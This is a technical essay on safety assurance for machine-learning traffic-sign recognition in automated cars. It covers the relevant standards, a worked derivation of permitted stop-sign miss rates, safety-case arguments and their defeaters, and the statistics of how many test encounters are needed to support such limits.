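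Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that controllability, as ISO 26262 defines it, depends on a driver reacting in time, so it can't be applied directly at levels 4 and 5. They propose two additional measures. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate the car. "Transferability" is how reliably the car's own fallback brings it to a safe state in time. Developers would report transferability separately for each type of fault and set of conditions. They would also compare the fallback claimed in the design with the one that tests support, since a car designed to stop on the shoulder can't do so at roadworks that have no shoulder. Transferability is of little use for assessing missed signs, because they don't trigger the fallback.

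ISO 21448 covers misses that occur even though nothing is broken. It groups scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. A faded stop sign in low sun may be a known unsafe scenario, while glare from a new glass building may be an unknown one until a car encounters it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) summarises the steps: engineers identify triggering conditions, reduce the risk, plan the tests, verify the car in known scenarios and search for unknown ones.

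Developers also have to justify the risk that remains. Abbaspour and colleagues list several accepted principles for doing this, including that the new system should be at least as safe as what it replaces, and that developers should reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A system can satisfy one of these principles but not the other. For example, a recogniser might miss fewer signs than human drivers but still fail the practicability test if a cheap second camera would halve its misses.

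A component with a low rating under ISO 26262 can still cause harm. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analyse a level 2 hands-off feature that mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway. They rate the error QM under ISO 26262, because the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is suitable. Under ISO 21448, the same error has severity S2 and controllability C2, and requires further assessment. A sign recogniser from a level 2 car may also have a low rating because the driver was considered responsible. If a developer moves it into a driverless car, that rating is no evidence that anyone examined what happens when it misses a sign.

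ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to components that use AI. It doesn't cover hazard analysis, so developers apply it using the results of an analysis done separately. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly for detailed product requirements. Developers have to construct a safety argument for their own project, and the document doesn't give an acceptable miss rate for stop signs. ISO published it in December 2024 and already lists it for revision.

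ISO/TS 5083 applies these ideas to the whole ADS. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as extending ISO 26262 to cars whose driver is no longer the fallback. The specification also covers monitoring, incidents and updates after release, and one annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. UL 4600 is about the safety case itself. Shinde and colleagues call it non-prescriptive, meaning developers can choose their own design but must provide evidence-based arguments, for example about fallback performance.

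### Deriving the permitted miss rate

This illustrative example uses invented numbers. A manufacturer decides to tolerate the car running a stop sign into conflicting traffic once in 10 million hours of driving. The car passes 10 stop signs an hour, and 1 in 100 of them has conflicting traffic. In 10 million hours, it therefore passes 100 million stop signs and meets conflicting traffic at one million of them. It may run the sign in only one of those million encounters, so the permitted failure rate per encounter is 10⁻⁷ / (10 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁶.

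The car stops if its camera detects a stop sign or its map shows one, so it runs the sign only when both fail. The rate of joint failure is c × m, where c is the share of encounters in which the camera misses the sign and m is the share of those misses in which the map also fails. This rate must stay below one in a million encounters.

| How often the map fails when the camera misses (m) | Limit on camera misses (c) |
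|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Always | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the map fails at 1 in 100 stop signs, independently of the camera, the limit in the top row applies. But the map might fail at 1 in 10 of the signs the camera misses, perhaps because overgrown signs cause errors in both. The camera's limit would then be ten times stricter. Testing the map alone could not reveal this, because its overall failure rate could still be 1 in 100.

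The bottom row describes a temporary speed limit that is not on the map, so the camera has to meet the whole requirement alone. (The tolerable rate for a temporary limit would need its own derivation, since such signs are rarer and missing one has different consequences.)

Current performance may be far from these limits. Lazar and colleagues reported a detection failure rate of 0.49% for Qualcomm's system, which is about 50 times the limit in the top row and 500 times the limit in the row below. The gap is too large to ignore, although the comparison is rough because their test covered many kinds of sign and may not resemble this car's ODD.

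The calculation also assumes that conflicting traffic is no more common when both channels fail than at other times. This may not hold if low sun causes the failures, because low sun coincides with the morning commute for much of the year. If conflicting traffic were present in 1 in 10 joint failures, the permitted joint failure rate would fall to 1 in 10 million. However, the calculation leaves out the car's ability to detect a crossing vehicle and brake for it. A developer could include that protection and relax the requirement on signs, but would then need evidence of how often the car brakes in time.

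Stopping when either channel reports a sign also creates a risk. If the authority removes a stop sign but the map still contains it, the car will stop where the driver behind sees no reason to. The analysis must therefore set a separate limit on false stops.

### From the requirement to a trained model

AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, takes a requirement like this through six stages: scoping, model requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers do the engineering and write part of the safety argument. The AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 is similar and continues with monitoring in operation. Both are iterative, so developers may return to the data or the requirement itself after a failed test.

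Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, has published a worked example of the ISO lifecycle for BSI, the British standards body. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the lifecycle to a stop-sign detector. The vehicle-level analysis first sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs in that distance gives the permitted chance of missing any one of them. Up to this point, the method is much like the derivation above.

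Hawkins then converts the requirement into one for single frames. The detector must correctly locate stop signs in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and cap the error in a sign's position at 1.2 metres. Eighty metres is enough to brake from moderate speeds but would not suit the roadworks sign, because slowing from 120 to 60 km/h in that distance requires hard braking, at about 5 metres per second squared.

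A detector can meet the 95% requirement and still miss far more signs than the limit of 1 in 10,000 allows. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, and a camera taking 10 pictures a second produces 58 frames in that time. A detector that fails in about three frames of every approach scores 95% and finds every sign. One that fails in every frame of one approach in 20, and in no other frames, also scores 95% but misses one sign in 20, which is 500 times the limit. Hawkins mentions that the system architect can specify how many successful frames the car needs per sign. A requirement on each encounter would have to include that number.

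*The missing link* (2021) offers a template, ISCaP, that links the argument about the car to the argument about a perception component through "hazardous misperception patterns", which are patterns of perception errors that can lead to harm. For the stop sign, a developer might define the pattern as no detection in any frame between 80 and 48 metres from the sign, because a car needs 48 metres to stop gently from 50 km/h. Testers would count the approaches with that pattern instead of averaging over frames.

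In the BSI example, developers next combine the three requirements into one score, mean average precision (mAP), which reflects missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted box overlaps the real sign. The model must reach 0.90. Two models could both reach that score even if one misses many signs and the other makes many false detections. Hawkins requires a justification that the threshold satisfies the original requirements, and AMLAS warns against relying on a single measure.

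The model has to maintain its score across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. Hawkins calls the list simplified, but it still produces 1,728 combinations. Photographing each of the 43 sign classes once in every combination would take over 74,000 pictures, and the example's dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations are impossible, but many of the rest will have no real picture. The developers add synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy-rain images.

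The pictures come from German roads, while the car is meant for Britain. The developers remove German signs that don't apply in Britain, but this doesn't add the British signs missing from the collection. They also discard surplus speed-limit pictures so that every class has a similar number. That makes sense for training a classifier to treat all classes alike, but it could remove useful examples of speed-limit signs, which matter at roadworks.

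Training starts from a network previously used in a self-driving truck. The developers train many candidate models and choose one by weighing misses against false detections. People who did not develop the model assemble new verification data, with extra examples of difficult conditions such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The chosen model keeps its mAP of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a strength of 0.5. Someone still has to convert that strength to visibility in metres before the result can define a limit of the ODD.

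If the detector fails in thicker fog, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the detector's developers to report the failure to the team responsible for the surrounding system. That team might restrict the car to lighter fog, but the car would then also need a reliable way to measure fog. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the same exchange in a case study of an AI that estimates battery charge. When the AI cannot meet its requirements, the team revises them together with the surrounding system's safety concept.

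The BSI example ends with tests of the component. AMLAS also covers deployment, when developers test the model on the car's own computer, because requirements such as reaction time depend on the hardware. Developers using AMLAS assume that the requirement they started from was correct, and leave the proof of that to the safety case for the whole car. A team could therefore fully demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 when the car needs 1 in 100,000 because of the map's shared weaknesses.

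### A short argument and the doubts that could defeat it

The main claim for the stop sign might be that, within the ODD, the camera and map both fail in at most one encounter in a million. This joint rate is the camera's miss rate multiplied by the map's failure rate when the camera misses the sign. The argument depends on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible defeating doubt |
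|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses at most 1 stop sign in 100,000 | The test encounters represent the ODD, and there are enough of them | Logged encounters checked against surveyed signs | The test routes had fewer faded signs than the ODD |
| The map fails in at most 1 in 10 of those misses | The map's record at missed signs predicts its future record | A survey of the signs that the camera missed | The map was built with similar cameras |
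| The car stops if either channel reports a sign | The software treats one report as sufficient | Tests in which engineers switch off one channel | The software deletes some signs before the planner receives them |
| One joint failure in a million encounters is tolerable | The calculation follows from the tolerated event rate | Counts of stop signs and traffic | Conflicting traffic is more common when both channels fail |

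Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, reasons to doubt the support for it. A log of 50 missed signs in 100,000 encounters would rebut the claim about the camera. Learning that testers had cleaned the signs would undercut the claim, because the test would no longer show that the camera is good enough, though it still might be. The doubt about deleted signs is also realistic. Hawkins notes that the car's database of surrounding objects has limited capacity, so the software has to merge or discard some of them.

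*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes a systematic search for defeaters part of building the case. Earlier formats connect claims, arguments and evidence, often in a diagram, but developers can leave doubts unwritten. Assurance 2.0 includes doubts in the diagram. It also restricts arguments to a few types of step, such as making a vague claim concrete, splitting a claim into parts or doing a calculation, and justifies the steps with "side claims". In the stop-sign argument, multiplying the two rates is a calculation, and its side claim is that m was measured in cases the camera missed rather than across all signs.

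The team investigates each doubt that someone raises. If the doubt holds up, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to general-purpose AI models. Suppose the team finds that the mapping company used the same camera and model as the car, and that the map lacks every sign the camera missed. Then m is 1 instead of 1 in 10, and the camera needs a miss rate of one in a million. The developer would have to revise the argument, and could do so by collecting much more evidence, adding a different second channel or removing some roads from the ODD.

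Some doubts will remain unresolved, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that developers must explicitly accept them before they can complete the case. Readers can then at least see which risks the company chose to accept. The paper also describes a simple confidence score, the number of resolved doubts out of the total. A case can score three out of four even if the unresolved doubt is a serious one, such as whether the test signs were representative. A developer can also raise the score by adding trivial doubts and resolving them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby reject any single measure of confidence and instead consider the positive case, the doubts and the residual risks separately.

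### Persuasion, missing hazards and assumed independence

Readers have good reason to be sceptical of the safety case, because the developer who writes it also wants to sell the car. Chen and colleagues observe that developers sometimes draw up the diagrams to document decisions they have already made. A well-organised diagram can also make weak evidence look rigorous, because the notation shows how claims are connected but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

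*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats the safety argument as work that continues throughout development, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 does too. If a team writes down the required miss rate and the rules for choosing test routes before testing, it can't quietly select the routes where the car did well. Assurance 2.0 goes further by having people build counter-cases, which argue that the system lacks the claimed property. Still, Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining problems. If the same company writes both the case and the counter-case, an outside assessor with access to the raw logs is probably a better safeguard than the counter-case.

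People can only write down doubts about hazards they have thought of. ISO 21448 therefore requires a search for unknown unsafe scenarios, and Hodge and colleagues propose automating part of it. In their system, one language model generates scenarios from the requirements and a description of the environment, and another critiques them. The system runs the improved scenarios in simulation, then either varies those that exposed problems or tries something new. Hodge and colleagues report that it found more hazards than baseline methods did.

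Their scenarios involve obstacles, waypoints and goals for autonomous robots, so the result doesn't transfer directly to reading signs. A similar system could probably generate a case that a committee might overlook, such as a stop sign half hidden by a banner. It could not find a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out, such as dirt on the lens. The remaining gaps have to be found on the road, which is why the ISO lifecycle includes monitoring and periodic re-evaluation of the argument.

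Developers can easily assume, without noticing, that the camera and the map fail independently. AMLAS allows them to relax the requirement on a model when other components provide redundancy, which is reasonable if they have measured how much protection the redundancy gives. In the example, assuming independence relaxes the camera's requirement tenfold. The best way to test that assumption is to measure m directly by checking the map at every sign the camera missed. But a camera that misses 1 sign in 100,000 must pass 10 million signs to produce about 100 misses, which takes a million hours of driving at 10 signs an hour. Developers could get a rough estimate sooner by checking the map at signs that are faded, overgrown or badly lit, where misses are most likely. Until they have some evidence of this kind, the cautious choice is to set the camera's requirement as if there were no map.

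### When one network does everything

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which each machine-learning component gets its own safety requirements based on how it could contribute to a hazard. But a car that uses one network to turn images directly into a trajectory has no separate sign recogniser to which the limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply.

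The developer can apply the requirement to the car's behaviour instead. If the map is one of the network's inputs, it no longer counts as a separate channel, and the whole car must fail to stop at no more than one stop sign in a million. The car might meet that limit only because the junctions look like places where cars usually stop. Testers could repeat an approach on a closed track with the sign covered, or replaced with a yield sign, to find out whether the sign affects whether the car stops.

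Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the British company Wayve, apply Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's single-network system. They divide the argument first by stage of the development process, rather than by component, and then by people, tools, methods, materials, environment and measurement. This gives at least 150 parts. For example, the evidence that the right people test the car includes the test manager's CV and a check of their qualifications. The dataset is a central piece of evidence and has its own quality score. An assessor could use all this to judge whether a competent team had looked for gaps in the stop-sign data. However, the published examples list the documents a developer should have but include no test results, and a well-run process can still produce a network that misses faded signs.

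Other proposals add checks around the network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a separate safety layer that monitors an end-to-end driving model through intermediate outputs such as obstacle detections and lane estimates. If the car missed a stop sign, such a layer might still stop it for crossing traffic. The layer would be less useful at roadworks, where a car that missed a speed-limit sign could drive at twice the limit with no obstacle in its path until a worker steps out. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also predicts that practical systems will need such runtime limits, and finds that the public evidence for end-to-end driving still consists mostly of benchmark scores rather than formal guarantees.

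Driving models that also process language raise further hazards. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) analyse models that combine vision, language and action, and can take instructions from passengers. They extend the ISO 26262 analysis to cover safe instructions as well as dangerous ones, and provide argument templates for accepting the former and rejecting the latter. An instruction to keep going at a stop sign would be a natural test. Their example is SimLingo, a camera-based model that drives in a simulator, and one of its goals is to process camera information "properly". To cover signs, a developer would have to replace "properly" with a measurable criterion.

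*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in cars and concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for them. One of its two main concerns is delay, which matters even when the model reads a sign correctly. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 14 metres during each extra second of processing, which leaves that much less distance for braking.

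A developer could also train the network to report the signs it has found alongside its trajectory. Testers could then count missed signs again, and the limit on missed signs could apply to this output. But the network might report a stop sign correctly and still plan a path through the junction without stopping, so the safety case would need separate evidence that the car acts on the signs reported.

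## Test data and the number of signs needed

In the stop-sign example, the camera may miss at most 1 sign in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, depending on how often the map fails at the same signs. Testers can check either limit only by showing the recogniser many separate signs.

### What a test without misses proves

Suppose a recogniser misses a share p of all stop signs and each encounter is independent of the rest. The chance of no misses in n encounters is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no misses, p is probably small but may not be zero. As an upper bound, they can take the value of p that would give this result only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 30,000 encounters without a miss give an upper bound of 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

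If the recogniser misses one sign, the testers must include the chance of exactly one miss and solve (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05. The bound rises to about 4.74/n, so supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 encounters.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for 1 in 10,000 | Encounters needed for 1 in 100,000 | Chance that a recogniser five times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
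| 0 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 474,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 630,000 | 87% |

The shortest test, which allows no misses, is risky for the developer because a recogniser with one-fifth of the permitted miss rate still fails it nearly half the time. A longer test that allows one or two misses gives a good recogniser a better chance of passing without making a bad one more likely to pass.

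The 95% means that if a recogniser's true miss rate were worse than 1 in 10,000, a test of 30,000 encounters would reveal at least one miss at least 95% of the time. The chance that a recogniser that passes is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on what engineers knew about the recogniser beforehand.

Testers must choose the number of permitted misses before they start. Suppose they plan for 30,000 encounters, see one miss, and extend the test to 47,000. A recogniser exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn against extending a failed test for this reason. They also examine sequential tests, which let testers evaluate the evidence continuously and stop when it is strong enough. However, at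 99% confidence, a sequential test can be shorter than the ordinary one only if its designers accept a chance of about 92% or more of rejecting a good system.

### Frames and repeated passes

At 30 frames per sign, a million frames come from only about 33,000 encounters. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a million when applied to frames and 1 in 11,000 when applied to encounters. The encounter figure is the right one because all the frames in one approach show the same faded paint or overhanging branch, so a recogniser that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next.

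In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) make a similar distinction for software that monitors an automated car's decisions. They count each decision as one trial, however many camera samples went into it, and warn that successive decisions may still not be independent. For a stop sign, each encounter is naturally one trial because the car has to stop once.

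Repeated encounters with the same sign can also provide less evidence than encounters with different signs. Suppose a test car collects its 33,000 encounters by passing the same 1,000 signs 33 times each. A common approximation from survey statistics gives the effective number of encounters as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of encounters, m the number of passes per sign, and ρ the correlation between results at the same sign. If ρ is 0.1, the 33,000 encounters are equivalent to about 7,900 independent ones, and the bound weakens to 1 in 2,600. If the recogniser always gives the same result at the same sign, they are equivalent to 1,000.

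Dataset requirements often specify a number of frames rather than a number of signs. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a requirement that a test set contain at least 2,200 frames. If all of these frames showed approaches to stop signs, with 30 frames per sign, they would cover 73 signs. A recogniser could detect all 73 and still miss 4% of stop signs in service.

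### The German benchmark and newer data

The best-known public test of sign recognition is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, released in 2011. It has about 52,000 pictures in 43 classes, but they show only about 1,700 physical signs because there are 30 pictures of each sign. The final test set has 12,630 pictures of 421 signs.

In *Man vs. computer* (2012), Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues reported that people classified 98.84% of the test pictures correctly on average, and the best individual 99.22%. A committee of neural networks reached 99.46%. Its lead of 0.24 percentage points over the best person amounts to about 30 pictures, roughly the number taken of a single physical sign. This is weak evidence that machines read signs more reliably than people do, although the result deserved its fame as a milestone in image classification.

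Even a perfect score on the 421 signs would leave an upper bound of 1 in 140 on the error rate. The test set contains 270 pictures of stop signs, with 30 pictures of each sign, so it covers only nine stop signs. Classifying all nine correctly would be compatible with an error rate of 28%. The pictures are also cropped around the sign, so the benchmark tests only classification and cannot measure how often a recogniser overlooks a sign in a full camera image.

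The German dataset in the BSI example has the same number of classes and is about the same size. If it also has about 30 pictures per sign, it contains fewer than 2,000 physical signs, which is too few to support even a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Private datasets are now much larger. In 2026, Lazar and colleagues reported a detection failure rate of 0.49% for Qualcomm's system across 221,068 test sequences. If each sequence is one independent encounter, the upper bound is about 0.51%, so the estimate is precise. A system that detected every sign in such a test would have shown a failure rate below 1 in 74,000. The test was therefore large enough to check a limit of 1 in 10,000, and the system's failure rate far exceeded that limit.

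Public datasets for automated driving have become more varied but still don't fill this gap. Abbaspour and colleagues' review includes nuScenes, which has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, and KITTI, which was recorded in and around one mid-size city. Newer datasets add long-range radar for lorries or written reasoning about driving decisions. Companies with large fleets are probably best able to count missed signs, but outsiders can't examine their recordings.

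### Why one average is not enough

Suppose that 1 in 100 stop-sign encounters happens on a rainy night, and that a recogniser misses 1 in 200 signs in those encounters and none in any others. Its overall miss rate is 1 in 20,000, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000, but its miss rate on rainy nights is 50 times that limit.

To rule this out, the developer needs a separate bound for each group of encounters that might behave differently. Two kinds of sign (stop signs and temporary limits), day and night, dry and wet roads, and two countries make 16 groups. At 30,000 clean encounters each, the total is 480,000. The total rises if the developer wants 95% confidence in all 16 bounds together, because every extra test is another chance for a bad group to pass by luck. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the groups raises the requirement to about 58,000 encounters per group,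 or 920,000 in all.

The rarest group determines how much driving is needed. If only 1 encounter in 1,000 is with a temporary limit on a wet night, ordinary driving would have to supply 30 million encounters to include 30,000 of them. The developer can shorten this by sending cars to roadworks whenever it rains after dark, then weighting the results by how common each condition is in the ODD. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that justifies a specific reduction in road testing by this method. Engineers may also be wrong about why the system often fails on a particular route, and would then oversample the wrong condition.

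A developer might argue that some groups need fewer than the full number of signs, since a recogniser that reads stop signs at night in one country can probably do so in a neighbouring country. This argument is reasonable if the signs look the same and engineers have some evidence that darkness affects them equally. It is much weaker for temporary speed-limit signs, whose colours, mountings and supplementary plates vary between countries.

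### Label errors

Every test compares the recogniser's output with labels that record what someone judged each sign to be. At a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 30,000 encounters should contain about three misses. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the test also contains 300 label errors, and the test result depends on who finds them.

Engineers usually investigate when the recogniser appears to have missed a sign. If they find that a yield sign was mislabelled, they correct the label and the recogniser's score improves. But if the annotator and the recogniser both overlooked a faded stop sign, the label matches the output and engineers have no reason to look. Label corrections therefore tend to favour the recogniser unless somebody also checks cases where the two agree.

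Hawkins trains staff to label partly hidden signs and checks a random sample of their work. He notes that errors become more likely as the labelling team grows. The rule of three also applies to these checks, so a sample of 300 labels with no errors shows only that fewer than 1% are wrong. Sampling alone therefore can't show that the labels are accurate enough for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Automatic labelling reduces manual effort. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a reduction of up to 33–36% from one image-segmentation model and describe automatic checks for the resulting errors. However, if the labelling model and the recogniser were trained on similar images, both may miss the same sign. A list of signs compiled without the camera, such as a road authority's inventory or a survey on foot, is a better reference. For temporary signs, it might be the contractor's plan, provided that the crew followed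 it.

A sign that is unreadable at 80 metres is often clear at 10 metres, so a person reviewing the whole approach can use the later frames to label the earlier ones. This works only if the reviewer also looks at approaches where the recogniser reported nothing.

### Leakage between training and test data

If information about the test signs reaches the model during training, which engineers call leakage, the test measures memory as well as skill. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a video whose frames are split between the training and test data. With 30 frames per sign and a random 80/20 split of the frames, practically every sign in the test data would also appear in the training data. The BSI example sets aside 20% of the pictures in each class for internal testing, and its developers would need to keep all pictures of an individual sign in either the training data or the test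 data.

Training and test data need to be separated by location as well as date, since a stop sign photographed in March is still there in June. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of mapping models that examined two widely used datasets whose training and test drives revisited the same places. When the study's researchers split the data by location, the models performed significantly worse, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best no longer seemed reliable.

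A developer whose robotaxi is limited to one city still needs test results for signs that the model hasn't seen, because crews replace signs and put up new ones for temporary speed limits. Testing on familiar signs is less obviously a problem for such a car, since the test would resemble its normal driving if it encountered only the city's existing stop signs.

A test set can also become less reliable with reuse. Many developers continually find a fleet's mistakes, relabel the pictures and retrain the model on them. This is a good way to improve a recogniser, but a missed sign is no longer a fair test once the model has trained on it. Even without such retraining, if a team tries 50 models on the same test signs and keeps the best one, that model's score will be partly due to luck. The 30,000 signs must therefore be ones that were not used to train or choose the model.

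### Coverage of the ODD

The statistical bound applies to encounters like those in the test. If testers draw encounters at random from the whole ODD, rare conditions appear in proportion to how often they occur, and the bound covers even conditions that nobody thought of. For example, if an unfamiliar design of roadworks sign never appears in 30,000 random encounters with speed-limit signs, it could still make up as many as 1 in 10,000 such encounters. A recogniser that always misses it would then be just at the limit.

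Test routes are rarely a random sample, because drivers start from a depot, work in shifts and avoid flooded roads. A developer can compare the test data with weather records, traffic counts and sign inventories, but has to know which features matter. Abbaspour and colleagues treat completeness as a safety requirement for the data. Their example of an incomplete dataset is one with no night scenes for a car that drives at night.

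Verification data that concentrate on difficult cases, like those in the BSI example, have the opposite bias. They make weaknesses easier to find, but the share of signs missed in such a set is not the share missed on the road. The same is true of miss rates on synthetic images, and a thousand artificial versions of one photograph add no new physical signs.

### From signs to miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for RAND, a US research organisation. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. An automated car would have to drive about 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

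*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares this study's method with others. It cites the study's estimate that, if deaths occur during the test, about 5 billion miles are needed to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers.

Counting missed signs takes far less driving than counting fatal accidents, because a car meets stop signs much more often. At 10 stop signs an hour, the car would meet 30,000 in 3,000 hours, which is 75,000 miles at 25 miles per hour. The result doesn't cover pedestrians, and it supports a claim about deaths only through the hazard analysis that connects missed signs to deaths.

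ISO 21448 uses the same mathematics to set a validation target, the amount of testing that would show that a system meets its acceptance criterion. If A is the highest acceptable rate of a harmful event per kilometre and α is the permitted chance of passing a system that is worse, the system must drive −ln(α) / A kilometres without such an event. With α at 0.05, the distance is about 3 / A, as in the rule of three.

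Betschinske and colleagues explain the standard's example, an emergency-braking system that might brake needlessly. Under the acceptance criterion, it must not do so more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics provide that rate as the total distance people drive divided by the number of their rear-end collisions. An ADS that brakes for a stop sign in an advertisement creates the same hazard. If human drivers had one rear-end collision per million kilometres (an invented figure), the target would be 3 million kilometres without a false stop.

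The formula assumes that events happen one at a time, independently and at a constant average rate, and that the test routes cover the relevant conditions. The standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. The factor −ln(α) is 1 at 63% confidence, 3 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%, so a developer could cut the distance by two-thirds by choosing 63% instead of 95%. Betschinske and colleagues consider lowering the confidence level without a good reason a major threat to validity.

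At higher levels of automation, including driverless cars, the formula gives test distances that are too long to drive. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 in which roughly the same amount of road testing is considered appropriate for level 3 as for current level 2 systems. That amount is feasible, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

### Ways to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing. They concluded that none can fully replace it and that none is both widely accepted and fully worked out.

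One of the sounder methods is to count an event that comes before the harm and happens more often. If 1 in 100 missed stop signs coincides with conflicting traffic, as in the earlier example, a test that counts misses can be 100 times shorter. The developer can also measure separately how often the car meets a stop sign and how often it misses one. The chances of error add up, so two bounds at 97.5% confidence give a combined bound at 95%.

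Testing redundant channels separately could reduce the amount of test data needed even more. Showing a joint failure rate of 1 in a million directly takes 3 million encounters. If a camera and a map fail independently, and each fails at most once in 1,000 encounters, their joint failure rate is also at most 1 in a million, but each channel needs only about 3,000 test encounters. This reduction depends entirely on independence, which the faded and overgrown signs in the earlier example would undermine.

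Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate how often something worse will happen. For stop signs, engineers could record the distance at which the recogniser first confirms each sign. If it usually does so at 90 metres and occasionally at 60, they could fit a curve to the shortest distances and estimate how often the distance would fall below the 48 metres needed for gentle braking. Collision studies cited by Betschinske and colleagues used much less driving to obtain estimates consistent with traffic statistics, but the results were sensitive to the measure of closeness. The method would work better for signs that the recogniser reads late than for signs that it never reads. For example, the recogniser may fail completely on a foreign sign missing from the training data without producing any near misses.

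Testing selected scenarios finds particular weaknesses quickly, but engineers have no agreed way to convert the number of scenarios tested into equivalent miles of driving. They would have to know how often each scenario occurs on the road and whether the list is complete.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before road testing, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They express it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. However, priors that seem neutral give different answers. With a flat prior, the stop-sign test again needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice for representing no prior knowledge, reduces that to about 19,000 without any additional evidence about the recogniser.

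In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in a million". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the procedure as updating all of them and keeping the worst result.

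Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for that worst case. Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the assessor's prior confidence that the system meets it, and p the higher failure rate that the test is meant to rule out. After n encounters without a miss, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Under the worst-case prior, the system can only either just meet its goal ε or have a failure rate just above the limit p. In the second case, it is as hard as possible to distinguish from an acceptable system. Each encounter without a failure is slight evidence against the second case. For a p of 1 in 10,000 and an ε of 1 in a million, the formula gives the following requirements for 95% confidence.

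| Prior confidence that the goal is met (θ) | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 10% | 52,000 |

Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern for deaths. Their method requires 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident. RAND's figure is 275 million.

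Zhao and colleagues suggest that a prior confidence of 90% could come from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and especially from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A function that stops the car might be one such subsystem. That confidence is much harder to defend for a sign recogniser, because it is a trained model with no simple backup that can read signs. Published detection failure rates are near 1 in 200, so 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in a million before testing would be difficult to justify. A sceptical assessor would use a low prior confidence, θ, and require more signs than the rule of three does. Even unlimited testing without failures cannot support a claim of a failure rate below the goal, because the assessor's prior evidence supports only the goal itself.

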